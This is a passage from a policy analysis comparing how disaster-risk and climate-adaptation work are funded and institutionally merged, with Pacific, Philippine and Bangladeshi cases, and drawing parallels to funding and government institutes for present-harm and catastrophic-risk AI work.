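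The FTC's power to act against deception can also strengthen other laws. A safety plan that a company publishes because SB 53 requires it is a public statement, and the FTC can treat misleading claims in it as deception. But consumer law fits catastrophic risk poorly in other respects. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, which is difficult for a disaster that has never happened. The FTC also has no general power to require tests before a company releases a model.

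The FTC's approach also depends on its leaders' priorities. In 2024 the agency issued an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the order, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

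## Separate funding streams and attempts to combine them

Disaster officials and climate planners who agree on a project still need funding for it, and most donors keep separate budgets for the two fields. Work on present AI risk and work on catastrophic AI risk also have separate donors, although many are private foundations and companies with no treaty obligations.

### Who pays for disaster and climate work

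Aid donors pay for many DRR programmes out of their relief budgets. Mitchell and colleagues found that donors often set aside a standard share of humanitarian aid for them, usually 5 to 10 percent. This guarantees some money for prevention, but the amount rises and falls with relief spending. A donor that sets aside 10 percent and spends 200 million dollars on relief in a quiet year will spend 20 million on prevention. If a cyclone raises relief spending to 400 million the next year, prevention spending rises to 40 million, but only after the cyclone has done its damage.

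Donors spend much less on disaster prevention than on relief. UNDRR counted 133 billion dollars of disaster-related aid between 2010 and 2019, of which about 120 billion paid for emergency response and 5.5 billion for prevention and preparedness. Prevention and preparedness received about one dollar for every 22 spent on response, and about 0.5 percent of all aid. UNDRR later reported that about 2 percent of aid projects in 2019–2023 had DRR among their objectives. This figure counts projects, including those with DRR as a side aim, so it does not show that DRR's share of aid spending quadrupled.

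Mitchell and van Aalst blame weak incentives, since politicians gain little from preventing a disaster and foreign donors give generously after one occurs.

Adaptation money usually comes from the environment departments of aid agencies. These departments have trouble spending it through their own country programmes, so they pass much of it to international funds. The Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, manages the Least Developed Countries Fund, which pays for urgent adaptation in the poorest countries. The Adaptation Fund grew out of the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and drew its first income from a levy on carbon credits. The Green Climate Fund, the largest of the three, aims to split its money equally between adaptation and cutting emissions.

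### How applicants show that a project answers climate change

Under the UNFCCC, rich countries promised "new and additional" money for climate action. Without some test, a donor could relabel an old road project as adaptation and claim to have kept the promise. The funds therefore make applicants show what climate change adds to the need for a project, a requirement known as additionality. For the Least Developed Countries Fund, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

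1. Identify a climate hazard that is changing, using local records and projections.
2. Show whom or what the change will harm and how the project would reduce that harm.
3. Describe the baseline, meaning what the government would do if the climate stayed the same.
4. Subtract the cost of the baseline from the cost of the project. The fund can pay the difference, called the additional cost.
5. Name someone who will pay for the baseline.
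6. Get the approval of the country's contact point for the fund, usually an official in the environment ministry.

The other two funds are less strict about the subtraction. The Adaptation Fund pays the full cost of a project and does not require other contributors, but the whole project must then qualify as adaptation. The Green Climate Fund can pay full or additional costs and decides case by case. In April 2017 its board declined to approve a drought project in Ethiopia because some members thought it looked like ordinary development. The board approved a revised version six months later.

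Disaster specialists dislike the test because it directs attention to whatever climate change has altered, which may not be the most urgent danger. A town that floods every few years, and will flood about as often in 2050, has a weak claim on climate money. Mitchell and colleagues found that the Global Environment Facility applied the requirement flexibly, but applicants still had to supply a rationale, which was hard for disaster programmes. The last step is another obstacle because environment ministries often prefer projects that give their own staff a large role.

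The test also has a political purpose. Mitchell and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that some large donors and polluters opposed closer links between adaptation and disaster relief in UNFCCC texts because they feared having to pay for relief as well. Dropping the test might therefore lead donors to promise less, and developing countries would lose their main defence against relabelled aid.

### A road above the rising sea

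The test is easiest to follow for a single project. In *Pool funding to reduce disaster and climate risks*, Goering reports on a conference in Kathmandu where experts discussed how hard it is to pay for a road built higher than the expected rise in sea level. Suppose a coastal town needs such a road, and engineers recommend raising it by a metre. The first half-metre would keep out the storm surges the town already suffers, and the second would allow for future sea-level rise. The costs in the table are invented.

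| Part of the road | Cost | Likely payer | Why the payer might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road at the usual height | $10 million | Transport ministry or development bank | Other roads carry more traffic |
| First half-metre, for today's storms | $2 million | Disaster prevention budget | The budget is small and grows only after a disaster |
| Second half-metre, for sea-level rise | $3 million | Climate fund | Nobody has agreed to pay for the rest |

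The climate fund's 3 million dollars is a fifth of the total, and the town cannot use it alone because there is no road to raise. If the transport ministry has already spent its budget elsewhere, the project stops, even though each funder has acted sensibly under its own rules.

The town could argue that the government would never have built the road, so the baseline is zero and the additional cost is the full 15 million. The arithmetic is correct, but reviewers would then object that a new road is development. Harjeet Singh of the charity ActionAid told the conference in Kathmandu that donors contradict themselves by wanting adaptation built into a country's other plans while their finance staff ask, "Why should we fund development?"

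The boundary between the two half-metres is also uncertain. The sea has already risen, so part of today's flooding is an effect of climate change, and an applicant could defend several ways of splitting the 5 million dollars. Preparing the evidence also costs money, which a poor municipality has to spend before it knows whether the fund will pay.

A storm that destroyed an old road might solve the problem, because relief and reconstruction money could then cover the 10 million dollars and the climate fund would only need to pay for the extra height. Mihir Bhatt of the All-India Disaster Mitigation Institute told the same conference that the Indian state of Odisha had worked to rebuild homes and facilities to better withstand climate change. Combining the funds this way works only if the donors can agree before rebuilding starts, and it doesn't help towns that have not yet had a disaster.

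### The latest figures and the cuts

The UN Environment Programme's latest estimate is that international public finance for adaptation in developing countries was 28.2 to 31.7 billion dollars in 2024, as Global Issues' *The world is not ready* (2026) reports. This is about a tenth of the 305 billion dollars a year that the programme expects these countries to need by 2035. The 305 billion dollars excludes the private sector's own costs, which could double the total.

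Growth has nearly stopped, with the 2024 total only about a billion dollars above that of 2023. *Adaptation finance gap* (Watkiss, Butera and colleagues, 2025) had put the 2023 total at 26 billion dollars, down from 28 billion in 2022. A billion more than that is still below the new range, so the programme has probably revised its figures or changed what it counts.

In 2025 governments called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. Even if they meet that goal, the resulting 85 to 120 billion dollars a year would cover only 20 to 29 percent of needs after inflation.

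None of these totals reflects the aid cuts that followed. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and the OECD expected total aid from rich countries to fall by 9 to 17 percent that year. UN humanitarian appeals raised about 12 billion dollars in 2025, the lowest sum in a decade. Where prevention receives a fixed share of relief funding, cuts to relief automatically reduce it.

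The cuts continued in 2026. The United States left the Green Climate Fund in January, and Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 6 November 2026* (2026) reports that Britain reduced aid to Commonwealth countries, with nature projects hit especially hard. But adaptation finance between developing countries rose from 3.8 billion dollars in 2019 to 9.6 billion in 2024, and development banks probably lent much more in 2025. The UN Environment Programme therefore thinks countries could still have reached their goal of 40 billion dollars by 2025. Carbon Brief reported that the agency had warned a year earlier that they were likely to miss it.

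The adaptation and DRR totals also overlap. The OECD asks donors to tag aid projects by their aims, and a flood barrier can be tagged as both adaptation and DRR. Adding the two totals would count such a project twice, and comparing them makes the fields look more separate than they are.

### Funds that cover both fields

The World Bank founded its Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery in 2006 and later added adaptation to the aims of its country programmes. The facility does not have to follow UNFCCC guidance, so a single grant can cover present storms and future ones. But Mitchell and colleagues noted that, under its guidelines, countries were to coordinate through their disaster bodies, and the climate contact points had no explicit role. The facility could therefore combine the two subjects without bringing together the officials responsible for them.

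The Pilot Programme for Climate Resilience started from the climate side. The World Bank and the regional development banks set it up in 2008 to help a small group of countries build climate risk into their national plans and budgets. It could support a government's budget directly, so a transport ministry could use the extra money to build a whole road rather than only part of one. In Zambia, the programme's aims included a national disaster management policy. In 2014, an independent evaluation of the Climate Investment Funds, which include the programme, found that countries and banks were slow to spend money on approved plans.

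The Philippines has tried both a competitive fund and an automatic one. A 2012 law created the competitive one, the People's Survival Fund, with an opening balance of one billion pesos (about 24 million dollars at the time), to finance adaptation by local governments and community groups. The law also lets the fund pay for early warning and contingency planning for floods and droughts, so it covers much of what disaster offices do. But in the fund's first ten years, its board approved only six projects, worth about 310 million pesos. Small municipalities struggled to prepare the technical proposals, and those with the fewest trained staff often need the most help.

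The Philippine disaster law of 2010 requires each local government to set aside at least 5 percent of its regular revenue for disaster work and to hold 30 percent of that sum for emergencies. A municipality with 200 million pesos in revenue must therefore reserve at least 10 million, of which 7 million can pay for prevention and preparedness. It does not need to write a proposal or separate existing storm risk from the risk added by climate change. The drawback is that a poor municipality facing many typhoons gets less than a rich one facing few. The disaster fund does better than the People's Survival Fund on the tests of resources and durability, though local officials may still spend the money badly.

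The newest of these funds, the loss and damage fund, pays for losses that prevention did not avoid. Governments agreed to create it in 2022 and settled its rules a year later. Donors had pledged less than 800 million dollars by late 2025, when the fund opened its first call for projects, worth 250 million. It covers both sudden disasters and slow changes such as rising seas, which brings relief and climate policy closer together. But it covers only losses linked to climate change, so it cannot help a town after an earthquake. The fund is too new for there to be evidence on whether it pays quickly or reaches the people who suffered the losses.

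### Who pays for AI work

No public body adds up spending on present and catastrophic AI risk. The best list of funders for work on catastrophic risk is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that also makes grants. Its figures for 13 main funders add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million of the 2025 total, or 72 percent. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

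Present-harm work has no equivalent list. The largest dedicated source is probably Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years. Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community-led projects in education, work and culture. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, after a first fund of the same size in 2025. This money helps community groups decide whether and how to use AI, so only some of it pays for work against harm.

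| Source | Catastrophic-risk work | Present-harm work |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundations and donors | $566 million in 2025 and about $1.6 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting | Humanity AI: $500 million over five years |
| OpenAI Foundation | Part of about $250 million expected in 2026 for "AI resilience" | Part of the same sum, and part of the $50 million for community groups |
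| Governments | Safety institutes and research grants, no total | Regulators' ordinary budgets and research grants, no total |
| Companies | Internal research, mostly without published budgets; some outside grants | Internal research, mostly without published budgets; some outside grants |

Information about companies' grants is easier to find than information about their budgets. Manifund lists a promise by the chipmaker NVIDIA of computing time valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. On present harms, EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the research teams will control their own conclusions. NVIDIA's pledge is listed at 125 times the value of OpenAI's, but giving away the use of its own product costs a company less than the listed value.

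Governments are probably underrepresented in any such comparison. A civil rights agency that investigates a biased hiring tool pays for the work from its general budget and doesn't report it as AI spending. Some public money for present-harm research has also been cut. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants on misinformation and on diversity, both of which overlap with AI ethics.

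### Why the totals are uncertain

Several figures behind the 1.85 billion dollars are too broad. Coefficient Giving's expected billion covers all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder with an expected 100 million, also supports animal welfare. Longview Philanthropy's 200 million was a target on a hiring page it has since taken down. Some of the money also appears twice, for example when one listed funder gives to another.

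Other figures are too low. Coefficient Giving's public database omits a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution. Funders also revise old entries. The recorded 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

The size of even a single grant can be hard to establish. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving granted 36 million dollars to Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, while Manifund reports that the grant was more than 70 million dollars over two years. The smaller figure may cover one year.

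Grants can be hard to classify by subject. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from several countries. The foundation filed the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under "Just Societies", in a category for democracy and rights. Anyone sorting grants by funding area would have placed the same meetings on different sides of the divide between present and catastrophic risk in different years. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme is larger and also hard to classify, because it covers biological threats and model safety as well as AI's effects on young people. By November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of its resilience grants, so outsiders could not divide the total between present and catastrophic risk.

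### Does the future-oriented field attract more money?

In 2008 adaptation had a larger budget than DRR and attracted more political interest. Private foundations similarly give more to work on catastrophic AI risk than to work on present harms, and the gap is probably wider. Humanity AI's pledge averages about 100 million dollars a year, while the funders on Manifund's list expect to spend more than ten times that in 2026. Even if only half of their money went to catastrophic-risk AI work, the gap would remain large. But foundations that fight discrimination may pay for AI work through general grants to civil rights groups, and neither total includes those grants.

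The pattern is much less certain when all funding sources are counted, because regulators and courts do much of the work on present harms and there is no estimate of what they spend on it. Political interest does not clearly favor one kind of work over the other. Governments founded safety institutes and held summits on advanced AI, but Europe's binding laws and many enforcement cases started with concerns about rights and consumer harm. Catastrophic-risk research is not clearly the newer field either, since both research communities took their present form at about the same time.

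The larger sum does not settle the distraction argument either, because AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. If it stopped funding AI work, it might well move the money to another cause, such as global health.

The two future-oriented fields also depend on different kinds of donors. Adaptation relies on governments, which can cut aid after an election, while catastrophic-risk work relies on a few people and institutions, many of whom hold AI wealth. Stan reports that the next wave of funding depended on stock market listings by AI companies. Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since listed its shares. He asks how likely the leading developers are to lose 80 percent of their value within two years. He suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major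 donor, are heavily exposed.

A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That may be true for research on future systems, but employers and benefit offices would keep using the systems they already had. A fund for both fields that relied on AI fortunes could therefore lose its income while its work on present harms was still needed.

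### Joint and neutral funds for AI

Several funds pool money from different donors for AI work. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than 27 million pounds whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, lets several donors share one application process and expected to grant about 45 million dollars in its first round. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than 10 million dollars that leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in 2023. Manifund found no new grantees from that fund in 2026 and thinks it is winding down. All three mainly serve AI safety, so they don't combine the two fields.

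Projects that serve both fields can therefore face the same problem as the coastal road. Suppose a non-profit wants to test commercial AI models for bias and for help with cyberattacks. Engineers, computers and secure access cost 2 million dollars a year, and each set of tests adds half a million. A present-harm funder might pay for the bias tests and a catastrophic-risk funder for the cyber tests, while each expects the other to cover the shared 2 million.

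Some funding rules encourage this separation. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for new organisations, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic AI risk, and Humanity AI's call has its own list of subjects. But AI donors are freer than climate funds to pay for general capacity. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are unrestricted, the Packard Foundation gave its 2026 grant as core support, and Coefficient Giving made a three-year general grant of 25.6 million dollars to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety.

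No large fund appears to exist explicitly to support both present-harm and catastrophic-risk work, but a few come close. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn founded mainly to reduce the risk of extinction, ran a Fairness Track in 2026 and recommended about $8 million of its $63 million through it. The track's name doesn't show how much of this went to work on discrimination. The round was also the first with two main donors, and the chief executive of the company that organises it admitted that the process caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Running three tracks for two donors may have contributed, but the chief executive did not separate the causes.

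Public science agencies could be more neutral funders. The US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA run AI Forge, which offers university teams about 1.5 million dollars each for a year of work on subjects such as robustness and interpretability. Interpretability interests both communities, but defence money may put off present-harm researchers who regard military AI as one of the harms.

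Private donors also raise concerns about independence. The OpenAI Foundation pays for work of interest to both fields, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a group that depends on its grants may hesitate to criticise the company. Other funders have rules against such conflicts. Astralis, a pooled fund based in Britain and Sweden, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving says that by default it donates its equity in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees work on. A joint fund would probably need both rules before groups working on present harms trusted it.

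The Packard Foundation may come closest to being a neutral funder, because it belongs to Humanity AI and also supports the scientists' dialogues on AI safety. But its two grants for the dialogues total only $450,000, and it made them separately from its contribution to Humanity AI, so the people on each side can receive its money without working together.

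## Merging national plans and agencies

A donor who wants to fund disaster and climate work together still needs a government office that can spend the money on both. Governments have tried to meet this need by writing joint plans, setting up joint committees and moving their disaster and climate offices into the same ministry. Small Pacific island states have gone furthest, partly because their disaster offices are tiny, some of which have had only one member of staff.

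### Seven obstacles and few results

Islam, Chu and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 peer-reviewed studies on linking DRR and adaptation, following the PRISMA guidelines for reporting how studies are found and selected. They found seven main obstacles: lack of capacity, gaps in policy, mismatches between the fields, failures of governance, poor coordination, shortage of money and obstruction by influential decision makers. They saw political economy behind all seven, meaning that influential people have an interest in how money reaches each field.

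The international Red Cross federation's *World Disasters Report 2020* gives a similar explanation, that old divisions persist partly because government agencies compete for foreign money and technical help. An office that merges with its rival may lose its direct access to a donor, so its head may have good reason to delay integration even while supporting it in public.

Islam and colleagues set out to state the case for integration, identify the obstacles and suggest further research. The obstacles they list explain why integration stalls, but the paper does not compare losses or budgets before and after a reform, so it can't show that people are safer where integration succeeds. Few studies would have supported that comparison, and Hallwright and Handmer (2021), in *Progressing the integration of climate change adaptation and disaster risk management*, also note a lack of evidence on the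 effects of particular models. Islam and colleagues used only peer-reviewed work, so they left out government progress reports and donors' evaluations, which hold much of the detail on the Pacific.

### Tonga's joint plan

Tonga was the first Pacific country to adopt a joint plan. In 2009 its environment ministry led on climate change, while an emergency office under another minister handled disasters. Foreign donors were paying for overlapping projects in the same communities. Niskanen (2013), in *The Pacific Experience in Developing Policy and Legislation on Disaster Risk Reduction*, a study for the UN's disaster agency, describes how officials wrote the plan:

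1. In October 2009 they won the support of the two ministers and then of the Cabinet, with help from two regional organisations, one for the environment and one for geoscience and disasters.
2. They merged the government's climate working group and its disaster task force into one task force.
3. They consulted vulnerable communities on Tongatapu, Vava'u and Ha'apai between November 2009 and January 2010.
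4. They looked for gaps that existing projects did not cover, ranked them and estimated the costs.
5. The Cabinet approved the plan in July 2010.

The joint plan merged the committees but not the climate and emergency offices, which still reported to different ministers. A 2012 proposal to combine the offices did not immediately succeed. A small secretariat ran the plan, and Australia agreed to pay for it until 2014.

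The plan quickly became well known. SPREP's *JNAP Development and Implementation in the Pacific* (2013), a review for the region's environment organisation, found that Tongan ministries and charities cited the plan in their funding applications and that donors were guided by it. But donors still paid project by project, and Tonga had trouble getting them to report their total spending. The government also had no effective system for monitoring results.

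According to Niskanen, most of the money under the plan went to climate activities. Officials proposed to correct this by giving the emergency office a permanent representative in the secretariat. Communities wanted visible measures such as warning sirens, which Niskanen reports would have made them take the awareness campaigns more seriously.

By the time the first plan was running out, the government had put both offices into one large ministry, which also covered energy, weather and communications. The climate division then asked European donors for 100,000 euros to prepare a second plan and strengthen a national climate fund. The request, the Government of Tonga's *Improve good governance for effective management, coordination, implementation and financing*, reports that several section-head posts were vacant, including the one for DRR. The division also admitted that other ministries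 had paid little attention to climate risk because it ran most adaptation projects itself.

The division expected the Cabinet to endorse the second plan by mid-2016. The Cabinet endorsed it in May 2018, according to the Pacific Climate Change Portal's *Tonga launches new 10-year Joint National Action Plan*, so the country had no current plan for more than two years. The end of Australia's funding probably contributed to the delay, though staff shortages and the creation of the new ministry may have mattered as much. PreventionWeb reports that the minister thanked five foreign and international funders at the launch.

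The second plan runs to 2028 and contains 92 activities. For the Government of Tonga's *Progress Report of the Joint National Action Plan 2* (2021), officials asked the bodies responsible for 22 targets whether they had put their activities into their own corporate plans, on which ministries report every quarter. The bodies said they had done so for 79 percent of the activities that build resilience directly, 76 percent of those on finance and 50 percent of those on regional cooperation.

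This is better evidence of changed practice than a Cabinet endorsement, because a corporate plan guides a ministry's ordinary work. It is still fairly weak, since the ministries graded themselves, planned activities may never happen, and the government's list had no ministry next to nine of the 92 activities. USAID paid for the design of the monitoring system and part of the report but has since closed, so further monitoring may need another funder.

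In January 2022 an undersea volcano erupted near Tonga's main island and sent a tsunami across the country. A plan that covered only climate hazards would not have covered the eruption or the tsunami. Few people died in Tonga, but many had moved to high ground on their own, and nobody appears to have measured what the joint plan contributed.

### Vanuatu's joint board

Vanuatu began with a committee and later added a ministry, a law and a policy. It had long treated disasters as a security matter. According to Hallwright and Handmer, police officers originally made up most of the National Disaster Management Office's staff, and the office remained under police jurisdiction until around 2011.

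By then the government had a task force on DRR and a separate advisory committee on climate change. Nalau, Handmer and colleagues (2015), in *The practice of integrating adaptation and disaster risk reduction*, report that the two bodies had similar members, so officials combined them. The resulting National Advisory Board on Climate Change and Disaster Risk Reduction has met since 2012 to consider project proposals and coordinate work across the government. Civil society groups also have seats on the board.

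In 2013 the government created a ministry that took in the disaster office, the weather and geological hazards department and the board's secretariat. Two years later Cyclone Pam caused losses and damage worth more than 60 percent of Vanuatu's annual economic output. Government officials told Hallwright and Handmer that the storm led to a review of the rules and further encouraged integration. A 2016 law gave the board a statutory basis. The ministry also gained a separate climate change department that year, so the two fields now share a minister but still have their own offices.

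Hallwright and Handmer's strongest evidence is the national budget. The government allocated 10 percent of it to resilience and natural resources in 2018 and 15 percent in each of the next two years. They suggest that this may be the highest share in the world and contrast it with the 5 percent that Philippine local governments set aside for disasters. The categories differ too much for a fair comparison, because managing natural resources includes much that has little to do with cyclones. The figures are also for planned spending. The board has no power to approve or reject ministries' budget requests.

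The staff unit that supported the board depended on funding from European Union and World Bank projects. Nalau and colleagues found that the unit struggled to manage these projects while also coordinating the whole government. Other departments were unsure who was now responsible for which tasks.

People close to the reforms wrote both studies. Several of Nalau's co-authors worked for the governments they wrote about. Hallwright had worked in support of disaster management in Vanuatu, and none of the 13 people he interviewed represented a village or a provincial government. These authors know how the offices work but are less well placed to judge what changed outside the capital.

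Villages may have needed the reform least, since charities, the Vanuatu Red Cross and the disaster office set up the first Community Disaster and Climate Change Committees in 2008, four years before the national board existed. Hallwright and Handmer suggest the committees came early because villagers don't treat a cyclone and a changing climate as separate problems. People they interviewed wanted the committees to have better access to national money.

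### Other islands and a regional framework

The Cook Islands show that putting the climate and emergency divisions in the same office is not enough to make a joint plan work. Both divisions sit in the prime minister's office, and the government approved a joint plan soon after Tonga's, but SPREP found that few people in the country paid it much attention. Many of its projects were already under way, so local people saw few results that came from the plan itself. SPREP thought Tonga's stronger arrangements for running its plan might explain the difference.

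Tuvalu also adopted a joint plan, but it had too few officials to carry it out, and those it had were often away on official travel. Solomon Islands decided against a joint plan like Tonga's because it already had several national plans, some drawn up by outside funders with little regard for national priorities. Its officials instead tried to build disaster risk reduction and climate adaptation into development planning. Nalau and colleagues describe one clear success, in which the officials noticed that two large donor proposals covered much the same activities in the same places and negotiated with the donors until the projects complemented each other.

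Pacific leaders also merged their regional agreements. In 2012 they decided to replace one framework on disasters and another on climate change with a single document, the Pacific Community's *Framework for Resilient Development in the Pacific* (2016). It runs from 2017 to 2030 and has three goals:

- integrated adaptation and risk reduction;
- low-carbon development;
- disaster preparedness, response and recovery.

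The framework merges adaptation and risk reduction, where the two fields overlap, and sets separate goals for emissions cuts and emergency response. This division is sensible because rescue teams and energy planners would gain little from a joint programme. But the framework is voluntary, and each government can choose from its long list of priority actions. The Pacific Resilience Partnership was set up to put it into practice.

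*Disaster risk reduction and climate change adaptation in the Pacific* (Hay, 2012) studied seven countries and found that integration was typically low in day-to-day operations. The best evidence of what changed afterwards comes from the Pacific Risk Resilience Programme, which Australia funded with 16 million Australian dollars from 2012. The UN Development Programme and a charity ran it in Fiji, Solomon Islands, Tonga and Vanuatu. They placed staff inside ministries and local governments so that ordinary planning would account for disaster and climate risk, an approach known as mainstreaming.

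UNDP reports, in its notes on the *PRRP Mid-Term Evaluation*, that the programme created 25 government posts. Programme funding had ended for ten of them. Governments had taken on eight of those, and outside money paid for another. That is a good record for a donor project, although the figures come from the agency that ran it and show retention for only those ten posts. The independent evaluators found that the programme was on track, but that results were mixed across the four countries and the plans it had influenced were uneven in quality.

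The programme also influenced local practice more than most joint plans did. Vanuatu's agriculture ministry set up its own risk unit, and planners in western Fiji considered disaster and climate risk when they moved an entire village. These examples show that a few people with the right job descriptions can change decisions without a merger, but not how common such changes were. Practitioners told Nalau and colleagues that they could not tell whether their projects had produced lasting change, even though donors' reporting requirements took up much of their time.

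### Separate laws in the Philippines and Bangladesh

The Philippines passed its climate law in 2009 and its disaster law in 2010. The climate law created a commission under the president and required local governments to write climate action plans. The disaster law created a national council under the defence secretary and required the same local governments to write disaster plans and set up disaster offices. Each town must also have a land-use plan and a development plan, so a mayor with only a few planners has to cover the same river in several documents.

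Legislators kept the two bodies separate knowing that their subjects overlapped. The climate law describes the subjects as closely related and calls for DRR in climate programmes. To deal with the overlap, legislators gave officials from each body seats on or beside the other and asked towns to combine the subjects in their plans. The OECD found that fewer than half of towns had done so in their land-use plans by 2018. In 2020 the House of Representatives passed a bill for a single department of disaster resilience, but the Senate did not pass it.

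These duties are set by law, so they don't lapse as Tonga's joint plan did. But they create paperwork, which is the greatest burden for the smallest towns, which also struggled to apply to the People's Survival Fund.

Bangladesh also kept separate ministries for climate and disasters. Its environment ministry led the 2009 national climate strategy, which has disaster management as one of its six themes. A different ministry is responsible for disasters under a 2012 law. Officials have linked the fields at lower levels. For example, a donor-funded disaster programme that began in 2004 paid for a climate change cell inside the environment department.

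Bangladesh protects people from cyclones far better than the structure of its agencies suggests. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people and another in 1991 killed about 140,000, while Cyclone Sidr, a very severe storm, killed roughly 3,500 in 2007. The storms differed in strength and in where they landed, but those differences can't fully explain such a large fall in deaths. The government and the Red Crescent had built up a network of volunteers who spread warnings, and people could take refuge in thousands of concrete shelters. Most of this work was done before officials began to talk about integration.

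Better protection from a familiar hazard therefore doesn't require a merger. Integration may matter more for hazards that are changing. A shelter on a coast where the sea is rising needs a floor high enough for future storm surges, so its engineers need the climate ministry's projections. They can get these through a data agreement, which is much easier to arrange than a new ministry.

### Four designs

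Governments have used four main designs, often more than one at a time.

- In a merged ministry, one minister is in charge of both offices.
- In a host agency, one field's agency contains a small unit for the other field.
- Under a joint committee, two agencies keep their own staff and send members to a shared board.
- Under a shared plan, two agencies keep their staff and budgets and work from one document.

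The table applies the four tests to each design.

| Design | Examples | Practice | Resources | Durability | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged ministry | Vanuatu from 2013, Tonga's later ministry, Solomon Islands | Some change, though separate departments remain | Larger budget share in Vanuatu; vacant posts in Tonga | Good | No evidence |
| Host agency | Climate cell in Bangladesh, climate work in Philippine disaster councils | Real but small | Little money, often a donor's | Depends on the host | No evidence |
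| Joint committee | Vanuatu's board, Tonga's task force | Better screening of projects | Little of its own; donors pay the staff | Good once in law | No evidence |
| Shared plan | Tonga, Cook Islands, Tuvalu | Strong in Tonga, weak elsewhere | Helps to attract donors | Weak, since plans expire | No evidence |

The last column has no results for any design, and better research might not fill it soon. These countries are small, most of them used several designs at once, and severe cyclones are rare in any one place. Even the increase in Vanuatu's budget share has at least two plausible causes, because it followed both the new ministry and a devastating storm.

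A merged ministry is the hardest design to undo, but Nalau and colleagues identified a risk that once one office is responsible for integration, other departments may decide the subject is no longer theirs. Tonga's climate division described this problem. Niskanen also heard concerns that experienced disaster staff might stay with their old department when their work moved to a new one.

Placing a unit inside an existing agency is cheap and quick. But the unit then depends on an agency head whose main job is something else, so it is the first to lose support when money runs short or priorities change.

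Joint committees work best when they have paid staff and decisions to make. Vanuatu's board considers project proposals, so ministries have a reason to attend. If a committee only exchanges information, ministries soon send junior officials. Shared plans also need someone to keep asking ministries what they have done. Tonga had a secretariat to do this from the start, while the Cook Islands had much weaker arrangements.

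The best arrangement also depends on a government's size. Australian officials told Nalau and colleagues that they preferred to make integration every department's job, while officials from Vanuatu and Solomon Islands wanted one central office. A government with thousands of planners can spread the work across departments, although it may then find that no department has a budget for it. With only a dozen planners, a government gains more from putting them in one office.

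Larger governments have mostly left their agencies in place. UNDRR's *Disaster risk reduction and climate change adaptation* covers 16 countries in Europe and Central Asia and finds that a gap remains between the two fields despite progress in each. It mainly recommends coordination platforms, shared data, joint finance, and joint action plans on subjects such as early warning. It also recommends including disaster officials when governments make climate decisions. All of these measures resemble joint committees and shared plans.

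However, the lighter designs leave older habits intact. Officials quoted in *Disaster risk reduction and climate policy implementation challenges in Canada and Australia* blamed past arrangements for holding back joint work, and the paper argues for institutional reform. A coordination platform cannot do much to reduce flood risk if a planning department still approves houses on a flood plain.

### AI institutes with two mandates

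Governments have recently tried some of the same designs for AI, though there has been less time to see the results. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to work on both present and catastrophic risks. Its published priorities included weapons and loss of control, as well as privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In one early test, staff asked chatbots for career advice for teenagers and found that the suggestions changed with the parents' occupations.

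In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also gained a team, run jointly with the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. Its remit therefore still included present harms that counted as crime or security threats. The institute also continued to study how chatbots affect people, and in late 2025 it reported that about a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year.

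The British institute resembles a host agency, because its small programme on social harms was part of a body that the government had created mainly out of concern about the most advanced models. No act of parliament set out the institute's duties, so ministers could drop the work on bias with an announcement.

There is a reasonable case for narrowing the institute's remit. Britain already has regulators for data protection and equality, and they can enforce the law, which the institute can't. The change may also help a young organisation hire specialists and keep political support. But developers let the institute test some models before release, and the equality regulator has no such arrangement. When the institute stopped focusing on bias, the government lost its best chance of finding discrimination before a model reached the public.

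The US institute lost more of its original identity. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency that had already published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Under that framework, a trustworthy system must control harmful bias, among other things. NIST was therefore responsible for both catastrophic risk, mostly through the new institute, and fairness, mostly through the rest of the agency.

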